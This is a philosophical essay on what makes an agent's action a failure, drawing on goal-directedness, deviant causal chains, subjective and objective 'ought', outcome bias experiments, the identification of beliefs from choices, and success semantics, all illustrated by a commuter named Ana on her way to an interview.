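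However, whether the target is small depends on how an observer measures the possibilities. Arriving by nine is a small target if every minute of the day counts as a separate possibility, but not if "on time" and "late" are the only two. If size means probability, arriving by nine is a large target once Ana is on her way, because it is then the most likely result. An observer who could choose the measure afterward could therefore decide whether Ana's journey counted as an optimizing system.

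Robustness may also not be enough to make a system capable of failing. A cup of coffee in a kitchen ends up at room temperature whatever temperature it starts at, and returns there if someone reheats it. It seems to meet the definition, provided that room temperature counts as a small target. But if someone pours hot coffee into a thermos and it stays hot, the coffee hasn't failed at anything.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, see a missing requirement: failure should affect what the agent does next. On their account, an agent has many goals, and achieving one is often a means to another. They describe a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in his favorite kind of glass. He finds no ginger ale in the refrigerator or the pantry, tries a store and finally gets some at a café, but then he still has to find the glass. Error, on this account, is a lack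 of coordination within the network of goals and actions, as when one part relies on a result that another part fails to produce.

Behavior is therefore directed at a goal only if the agent begins it in relation to the goal, can adjust it along the way, and responds appropriately to how it ends. The agent moves on after a success, but after a failure it may try again, change its method, or abandon the goal and pursue another. Ana might call a taxi when the train stops. If it is too late for that, she might give up on arriving by nine and ask for a later appointment, which would still serve her goal of getting the job.

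These responses are evidence of what Ana wanted when she boarded the train, even though they come afterward. But a later response may reflect a new goal. In another of Barandiaran and Rama's examples, someone keeps swiping a bank card that doesn't register. At first he wants to pay, but soon he may only be testing whether the card or the machine is faulty.

The agent doesn't have to do any of this. Barandiaran and Rama count potential responses as well as actual ones. This is sensible, because Ana would still have been trying to reach her interview if she had fainted when the train stopped. But their account depends on what she would have done if she hadn't fainted, so it faces some of the same objections as the counterfactual account. Suppose a friend would have called at that moment with a better job offer. If Ana hadn't fainted, she would have lost interest in the interview, even though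 it was her goal when she boarded.

### Reaching the goal by accident

Interference can also bring about the result the agent wanted. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, discusses an unpracticed gunman who shoots at someone and misses. The noise startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. In another well-known case, a mountaineer wants to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip, and the man falls.

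Both men got the result they wanted, but neither killed his victim intentionally. The gunman performed an act, but its effects took an unexpected course. The mountaineer's hands slipped because he was nervous, so he didn't perform an act.

The gunman might say "So be it", since he wanted the man dead and the man is dead. Keil calls such a reply a mere rationalization, because it hides that the agent didn't intend what happened. The gunman could not have planned on an event he didn't foresee, and his approval afterward can't have helped cause his shot. If an intention could cover every possible way of reaching a goal, we would lose the distinction between what people do and what happens to them.

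It is harder to explain what the course of events deviated from. The gunman's plan didn't exclude the pigs, because he hadn't noticed them. Keil compares plans to novels. If Flaubert never says whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no fact about whether she has one. A plan likewise leaves many details open and includes only an unspoken assumption that things will go normally. Keil concludes that the gunman can say only afterward that he didn't mean to do it like that.

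Keil allows the gunman to make his earlier intention more specific but not to replace it, so he can't describe it however he likes. His state of mind when he was planning the shot already determined what he would have said if someone who knew the future had asked him about the pigs. His later answer is therefore a reconstruction of what he would have said then, and it is false if he would have said something else.

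Keil also adopts a test from Christoph Lumer, who asks whether the agent would have acted differently if he had known what would happen. Suppose a soccer player shoots and the goalkeeper slightly deflects the ball into the net. The player would presumably have taken the same shot if he had known, so he scored intentionally. The test is less reliable if the information would also have changed what the agent wanted. A gunman who learned about the pigs might have been so horrified that he no longer wanted to kill anyone.

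So to judge whether an action succeeded, an observer needs to know roughly how the agent meant to reach her goal. Checking that the result she wanted occurred isn't enough.

### If the goal or the range comes later

An observer who can name Ana's goal after the tree falls can say that she wanted to spend the morning on a stopped train, in which case the tree helped her. Barandiaran and Rama reject this way of assigning goals. They argue that if someone finds a 50-euro note on a walk, the walk doesn't become an attempt to find it, because the walker didn't set out with that goal.

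The counterfactual account seems to exclude the stopped train as well, since Ana would not have blocked the line herself if the tree had stayed up. But that depends on which circumstances the observer includes. Suppose her journey would have gone like this:

| What happens on the way | When Ana arrives |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Before nine |
| Her usual station entrance is closed | Before nine |
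| A tree blocks the line | At ten |

If the range includes only the first two circumstances, she was directed at arriving before nine, and the tree made her fail. If it includes only the tree, she was directed at arriving at ten, and she succeeded. If it includes all three, she would have missed each goal in at least one of them, so she was directed at neither and could not have failed at either. An observer who can choose both the goal and the range can therefore reach any of these verdicts without changing any fact about what Ana did or would have done.

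Even if the goal is named first, a failure can be excused when the conditions the agent is meant to handle are chosen afterward. Suppose a heater's goal is to keep a room at 20°C, and the room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. A heater that produces 3,000 watts can keep the room 30 degrees warmer than outside, so it reaches its goal on any night down to −10°C. If a fault cuts its output to 1,000 watts, the room reaches only 10°C on a night when it is 0°C outside. But if the seller can choose the range of outside temperatures after hearing the complaint, he can say that the heater is meant for nights of 10°C or warmer and that the cold was interference. He can make the same excuse after every cold night by narrowing the range again.

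The range has to come from something other than the heater's performance on the night in question, such as its specifications or how well it worked when it was new. If the seller tried to make the range less arbitrary by defining it as whatever the heater can in fact withstand, every night on which the heater failed to warm the room would fall outside it. For Ana, the range could come from her plan. If she left twenty minutes early to allow for delays, a ten-minute delay was within the range, and she can't blame it if she was late because she used up the spare time buying coffee. A tree that blocked the line for an hour was outside the range.

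When Ana acts, she must therefore have a goal, including a rough idea of how she will reach it, that is definite enough for some results to fail to meet it. Her plan, or some other standard, must also require her to overcome a certain range of disturbances. Nobody has to write down the goal or the range beforehand, but both must depend on facts about the time of her act, not on how it turned out.

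A goal is less than a full utility function because it only divides results into those that achieve it and those that don't, without specifying how much better or worse any of them is. Suppose a late train would make Ana an hour late, but a late bus only five minutes late. As with the quiet bus ride, whether she should take the bus depends on how bad being five minutes late is for her, which her goal of being on time doesn't determine. But if she takes the train and a tree makes her an hour late, her action has failed regardless of how bad being five minutes late would have been.

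If Ana cares only about being on time, an observer needs only her credences to judge her choice. But most people have several goals, and an observer who knows which goals are means to others still doesn't know how to weigh the rest. When the train stops, Ana may be able to reach the interview by paying $80 for a taxi. An observer who knows only that she wanted to be on time can say that her plan failed because of the tree, but not whether she should pay for the taxi.

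## Failure through false beliefs

Ana had been right about how reliable the train normally was, and the tree that blocked her line was an unusual event. A plan can also fail on an ordinary day because the agent was wrong about how things normally go. Suppose again that Ana consults an old timetable listing an express bus that no longer runs, and that it misleads her more this time. Her credence that she will arrive on time is 0.9 for the bus and 0.6 for the train, while the true chances are 0.6 for the bus and 0.9 for the train.

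Being on time still has a utility of 1 and being late 0, so by her credences the bus has an expected utility of 0.9 and the train 0.6. She maximizes expected utility by taking the bus. But by the true chances, the bus has an expected utility of 0.6 and the train 0.9, so her choice lowers her chance of arriving on time by 0.3.

Her mistake was believing that an express would run that morning. Her credence of 0.9 rested on that belief, but it isn't false in the same way, since it allowed for her being late.

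### Desires that rest on mistakes

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (Hume Texts Online), David Hume argues that a passion, his word for desires and emotions, can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on the false belief that something exists, or the person may choose means that are insufficient for her end because she is wrong about causes and effects. Ana's case fits both descriptions, since she wants to catch a bus that doesn't exist and misjudges what will get her to the interview. Hume adds that even then, strictly speaking, only the judgment is unreasonable. He holds that without a false judgment no preference is contrary to reason, not even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger.

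Hume also says that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's lesser good. His test can therefore miss a failure to maximize expected utility. If Ana wants only to be on time, knows that the train is more reliable and takes the bus anyway, she fails to maximize expected utility without making a false judgment. In the old timetable case, she makes a false judgment but still maximizes expected utility.

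Bernard Williams discusses a similar mistake in *Internal and external reasons*. A man who wants a gin and tonic believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams finds it odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has one. Yet if he drinks it, his desire for gin and his belief about the bottle explain why, just as they would if the belief were true.

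Williams denies that the man had a reason to drink from the bottle, because claims about a person's reasons are supposed to concern what it is rational for him to do, and not only to explain what he did. For Williams, a desire gives someone no reason to act if the desire itself depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong to think that the act would help satisfy it. The man's desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on a false belief, and drinking it won't satisfy his desire for gin. Williams still accepts that the man acts rationally relative to his false belief.

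Williams also allows that someone can have a reason without knowing it. Ana arguably had a reason to take the train, since one look at a current timetable would have changed her mind. He adds that the unknown fact must bear fairly closely and immediately on what the person does. Otherwise we say only that they would have had a reason if they had known.

### Two senses of "ought"

Ana should have taken the train in the objective sense of "ought", which takes account of facts she didn't know, but she was right to take the bus in the subjective sense, which depends only on her own point of view.

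Schwarz illustrates the difference with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve the symptoms without curing him. One of drugs B and C would cure him and the other would kill him, and she can't find out which is which. Suppose a cure has a utility of 10, relief 7 and death −100, and she thinks B and C are equally likely to be the cure. Giving either B or C has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, and giving A has 7. She therefore ought to give A in the subjective sense, but if B is in fact the cure, she ought to give B in the objective sense.

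Like the rescuer at the mine, Jill is right to choose an act that she knows is not the best given all the facts. Schwarz notes that doctors should examine their patients, even though it would be objectively better to skip the examination and start the best treatment at once. Someone who used only the objective sense could not explain why information is worth collecting.

So far Jill is ignorant but not mistaken. Schwarz also considers two cases in which she has a false belief. In the first, drug A has a side effect she doesn't know about, and not treating the patient would have been better. Schwarz still thinks she ought to give A. In the second, someone has thrown away drug A and put C in its packaging. Jill can't give A, so Schwarz says instead that she ought to give the drug in A's packaging, although it will kill the patient.

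This was the safer description from the start, as with the berries that might be poisonous. If she gave a switch a probability of 0.0001, the drug in A's packaging had an expected utility of 0.9999 × 7 + 0.0001 × (−100), or about 6.99, and was still her best option. Under this description, her false belief is about the state, not about which options she has.

The objective sense is also ambiguous, because "the facts" may mean the chances or what would actually have happened. The chances favored the train. But if delays on the train and the bus are independent, the train would have been on time and the bus late on only 36% of mornings. The reverse would have happened on 6%, and on the other 58% Ana's choice would have made no difference to whether she was late. So an observer who judges by actual results will usually find nothing wrong with her choice, even though she got the chances backward.

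### False beliefs and unjustified ones

A belief can be false even when the agent's evidence supports it. If the bus company's website still listed the express that morning, Ana's evidence supported her credences. If she relied on an old timetable with an expiry date on its cover, her evidence did not. An unjustified belief can also be true. If Ana saw the express on the website but ignored it and took the train because she had dreamed about a punctual one, her credences matched the chances by luck.

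| Basis of her belief | Her choice | By her credences | By her evidence | By the chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The website, which is out of date | Bus | Right | Right | Wrong |
| A timetable marked as expired | Bus | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| A dream, despite the website | Train | Right | Wrong | Right |

She maximizes expected utility given her own credences in all three cases. A critic who complains about the expired timetable is objecting to how she formed her beliefs, and knowing only that the express no longer runs isn't yet enough to make that complaint.

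The critic might say instead that she should have checked the timetable. But checking was an earlier option with its own expected utility. Suppose her credence that the timetable had expired was 0.05, and that if it had, switching to the train would raise her chance of being on time by 0.3. Checking was then worth 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 to her, and if it was any more trouble than that, she was right by her own credences not to bother. If her evidence supported a credence of 0.5, checking was worth 0.15, and the critic has a better case.

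### Judging decisions by their results

Observers who know how a decision turned out have trouble distinguishing these standards. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. The students rated the quality of thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

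When the operation succeeded, the average rating was 0.85, and when the man died, it was −0.05. Across all matched pairs of cases, good results raised the rating by an average of 0.70. The researchers asked eight of the students afterward whether they ought to take results into account. Seven said no, but they too had taken results into account in their ratings.

If a judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, he may reasonably suspect from a bad result that the risk was high and that she could have seen this. Baron and Hershey tried to exclude this inference by stating the probabilities. In another experiment they used gambles, where there was nothing more to know. They asked 40 people to rate, on a scale from −30 to 30, the reasoning of a man who could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. When he gambled, the average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he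 took the $200, the result of the gamble he had declined still affected the average rating, which was 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case online with 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could remember and repeat an earlier rating. Ratings in the success and failure groups differed by about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in the original study. The difference was still 0.64 among people who said results should not count.

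The decision makers in these experiments had accurate probabilities, so their bad results were bad luck. When a decision maker has a false belief, a second bias may add to the first. Baron and Hershey describe an experiment in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how a story ended and asked what probability others would have given that ending without knowing it. Their estimates were too high. Someone who knows that the express no longer runs may likewise overestimate how obvious this was to Ana, and wrongly call her false belief unjustified.

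### Was she mistaken, or did she want to be late?

Up to now the observer has known about the timetable. Suppose he knows only the true chances and sees Ana get on the bus. Let p(bus) and p(train) be her credences that she will be on time by each. Then

EU(bus) = p(bus)·u(on time) + (1 − p(bus))·u(late)

which is the same as

EU(bus) = u(late) + p(bus)·(u(on time) − u(late)).

The formula for the train is the same with p(train) in place of p(bus). Subtracting one from the other gives

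EU(bus) − EU(train) = (p(bus) − p(train))·(u(on time) − u(late)).

If Ana trusts the old timetable and wants to be on time, the bus's expected utility is higher by (0.9 − 0.6) × (1 − 0) = 0.3. If she knows the true chances and wants to be late, it is higher by (0.6 − 0.9) × (0 − 1) = 0.3. The margin is the same because reversing the sign of both differences leaves their product unchanged. So we can't tell from her act whether she made a mistake or was trying to miss her interview.

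The bus had a 0.4 chance of being late whatever she believed or wanted, so an observer who knows that chance learns nothing about her attitudes from her late arrival either. But whether her plan failed depends on those attitudes. If she wanted to be on time, it failed because of a false belief, and if she wanted to be late, it worked.

An observer who picks the goal that best predicts an agent's behavior can easily pick the wrong one. *Goal-directedness*, a post about how to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal, gives the example of a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water and can't get out. "It wants to be in the trap" predicts the wasp's behavior better than "it wants sugar". By the same reasoning, a chess player who usually loses to a stronger opponent seems to be trying to lose. The post proposes giving the agent a model of the world that may differ from the observer's,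 and penalizing every difference for the complexity it adds. The observer can then say that the wasp wants sugar but doesn't know about traps. This removes the absurd goal, but it also lets the observer adjust both beliefs and goals, which made Ana's two descriptions possible.

### When an outcome matters more in some states

A second choice could rule out the idea that Ana wanted to be late. If she accepts a free ride that is certain to be on time, the second factor in the formula is probably positive. However, an observer can also attribute different beliefs to Ana and adjust her desires to compensate, in a way that no further choice will reveal.

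So far, being on time has had the same utility in every state. Utility is state-dependent if the value of an outcome varies with the state in which it occurs. Let P be Ana's credences and u her utilities, and let Q be any other probabilities that are above zero wherever P is. Now define new utilities:

v(a,s) = u(a,s)·P(s)/Q(s)

Multiplying v(a,s) by Q(s) cancels the Q(s) and leaves P(s)·u(a,s), so every option has the same expected utility under Q and v as under P and u.

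Here is how this works for Ana, with being late at 0 throughout:

| | Both on time | Only the train on time | Only the bus on time | Neither on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence if she is mistaken | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Utility of being on time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credence if she knows the chances | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Utility of being on time | 1 | 1/6 | 6 | 1 |

The informed Ana assigns the bus an expected utility of 0.54 × 1 + 0.06 × 6 = 0.9 and the train 0.54 × 1 + 0.36 × 1/6 = 0.6, as the mistaken Ana does. She also wants to be on time in every state, so she accepts the free ride. If we adjust the utilities of other prizes in the same proportions, the two Anas will make the same choice from every menu, including any bets on the bus.

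It makes sense for the informed Ana to care more about punctuality when the trains are late and the bus isn't, because other candidates will probably be late and she will make a better impression by being on time. It is harder to see why she should care less about punctuality when only the bus is late than when both the bus and the trains are on time.

Savage excluded such descriptions by assuming that the same outcome is equally good in every state. In 1971 Robert Aumann wrote to him with a case where this seems wrong. A man deeply loves his wife, who needs a dangerous operation. He might prefer a bet that pays if she survives to a bet on a fair coin with the same prize, even if he doesn't believe she will probably survive, because money would mean little to him if she died. An economist who assumes that the prize is equally good for him either way would wrongly conclude that he thinks she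 will probably survive.

Savage's assumption picks out one set of credences for someone whose choices satisfy his axioms. But another set of credences, combined with state-dependent utilities, fits the same choices. We can't tell from Ana's choices alone whether the assumption is true of her, because that depends on what she cares about.

### Evidence beyond the choice

Economists who treat preferences as only a record of choices would deny that there is anything to find out beyond Ana's choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, for example, hold that two economic theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent, so they would treat the mistaken Ana and the informed Ana as the same.

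Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List also see no reason in principle to restrict the evidence to choices, since verbal reports and even physiological findings may bear on what people believe and want.

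If Ana's bag contains the old timetable with the express circled, that is better evidence of what she believed than her word afterward, because she would have a motive to blame the timetable if she had tried to miss the interview. Advice she gave to others may be better still. If a friend with an early meeting asked her how to get into town on time, and she wished him well and recommended the bus, her answer reflects her beliefs whether or not she wanted to be punctual herself.

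An observer can also correct Ana and see what she does. Hume says that his longing for a fruit he expects to taste excellent ceases as soon as someone convinces him he is mistaken. Suppose a passerby tells Ana at the stop that the express no longer runs, and she believes him. If she was mistaken, p(bus) − p(train) changes from 0.3 to −0.3, and she hurries to the station. If she already knew this and wanted to be late, she has learned nothing and stays where she is.

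This test is strong but not conclusive. Suppose the mistaken Ana was 95% sure that the express would run. An observer who wants to deny the mistake can lower this credence to 5%, multiply all her utilities on days with an express by 19, and divide them by 19 on days without one. Under this description, Ana still leaves for the station when she hears the news, because the news rules out the express days, which mattered much more to her. To reject the description, the observer needs evidence about whether she cared so much more on days with an express. If she planned her morning around being on time and never mentioned such a difference, he has little reason to believe there was one.

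### Beliefs that results do and don't correct

Often nobody corrects the agent, so she has to learn from what happens. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study agents who have false beliefs about the effects of their acts. Each agent has one or more causal models, which are sets of equations that determine some variables from others. An act sets a variable to a chosen value. The agent picks the act with the highest expected value according to her models, sees some of the results, and revises her beliefs.

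Their first example is a well-known story about colonial India. A governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, and people start breeding them to collect it. Halpern and colleagues rate the snake population from 0 to 2. Each point costs the governor 2 units of utility, and paying the bounty costs 1:

| | Snakes he expects | Utility he expects | Actual snakes | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
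| Bounty | 0 | −1 | 2 | −5 |

The bounty is the better option by the governor's own model, so he maximizes expected utility by offering it. When the number of snakes rises, he observes something to which he had given zero probability. He can't update his beliefs in the ordinary way, because that would require dividing by zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore specify what he will believe after each observation that his current models exclude, without supposing that he has thought about this himself. In the example he switches to the true model and withdraws the bounty, but the theory doesn't require him to switch to that model. An analyst who chose the governor's new beliefs after seeing his next decision could explain any decision he made.

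The withdrawal of the bounty is evidence that the governor did not originally want more cobras, because someone with that goal would have kept paying it.

In Halpern and colleagues' second example, the members of a tribe perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun won't rise otherwise. They expect a utility of 9 if they perform it and 0 if they don't. The sun rises each morning, as they predicted, so they never revise their belief. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, meaning that the act is optimal given the agent's beliefs and its results leave those beliefs unchanged. They prove that in a world without chance, an agent whose beliefs allow for the true model, at least as a fallback, will eventually reach a steady state. Her beliefs may still be false in that state, as the tribe's example shows.

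An outsider watching the tribe can't tell whether its members fear for the sun or simply enjoy the ritual. It would help if they all overslept one morning and found that the sun had risen anyway. They would then give up the ritual if it had no other value for them, but carry on the next day if they enjoyed it. The members might even skip a day on purpose if they suspected that their understanding of the world was incomplete. Halpern and colleagues add such agents to the theory by giving each act a probability of revealing something unforeseen and giving that discovery a value.

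When outcomes depend on chance, an agent may never settle on one option. Suppose Ana believes that either the train or the bus is on time 75% of the time and the other 50%, but she doesn't know which. In fact both are on time 50% of the time, and she pays attention only to the one she takes. While she takes the train, each punctual arrival multiplies her odds that the train is the better one by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each late arrival multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. One of each multiplies the odds by 0.75, so she eventually decides the bus is better and switches. The same then happens with the bus, and she keeps switching forever.

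Ana's beliefs in this example are false on every trip, but her two options are always equally good given the true chances, so she never makes an objectively bad choice. An observer who defined false beliefs as those that lead to bad choices would overlook hers.

### Defining true belief by success

A theory called success semantics nevertheless connects truth with successful action. Frank Ramsey suggested the idea in *Facts and Propositions* (1927). We might say that a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar to be poisonous, and mean only that it avoids eating them because of unpleasant experiences. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so the chicken's belief is true if and only if they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed this into a general definition in *Success Semantics* (1990). Roughly, a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that the acts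 it causes in combination with a desire fulfill that desire.

For example, Ana goes to the bus stop because she believes an express is coming and wants to be on time. Her act is sure to succeed if an express is coming, so her belief is true only if one is. The definition covers all the acts that the belief might cause in combination with different desires. This matters because Ana has a 0.6 chance of arriving on time by the ordinary bus, and her belief in the express would still be false if she did. A true belief doesn't guarantee success by itself, since a tree can block the line. A defender of the definition has to add that the agent's other relevant beliefs are true, including her assumption that nothing will get in the way.

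To find Ana's mistake with this theory, an observer has to know what she desired as well as what she did and what resulted, because success means fulfilling a desire. Suppose she arrives late. If she wanted to be on time, her act failed, and he should look for a false belief, such as the one about the express. But she may have wanted to be late, in which case her act succeeded and may have rested on the true belief that the bus was unreliable. These are the two descriptions that the formula for expected utility does not distinguish. If he names her desire after seeing the result, he can choose one that the result fulfilled, so he never has to attribute a false belief to her.

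Whyte recognized that the theory also needs an account of what desires are for. He proposed, in outline, that a desire is for whatever normally satisfies it, meaning whatever makes it go away and reinforces the behavior that led there. The word "normally" has to exclude cases where something else makes the desire go away. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected to a similar theory of Bertrand Russell's that if he wanted an apple and someone punched him in the stomach, taking away his appetite, the theory would imply that he had wanted the punch. Likewise, Ana may stop wanting to be on time once it is too late, but this doesn't mean that she wanted to miss the interview. As with the heater, an observer who can decide afterward what counts as normal can still choose the desire that suits his verdict. Ana's responses to earlier interviews, or to reaching them late, would give him evidence that he can't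 choose.
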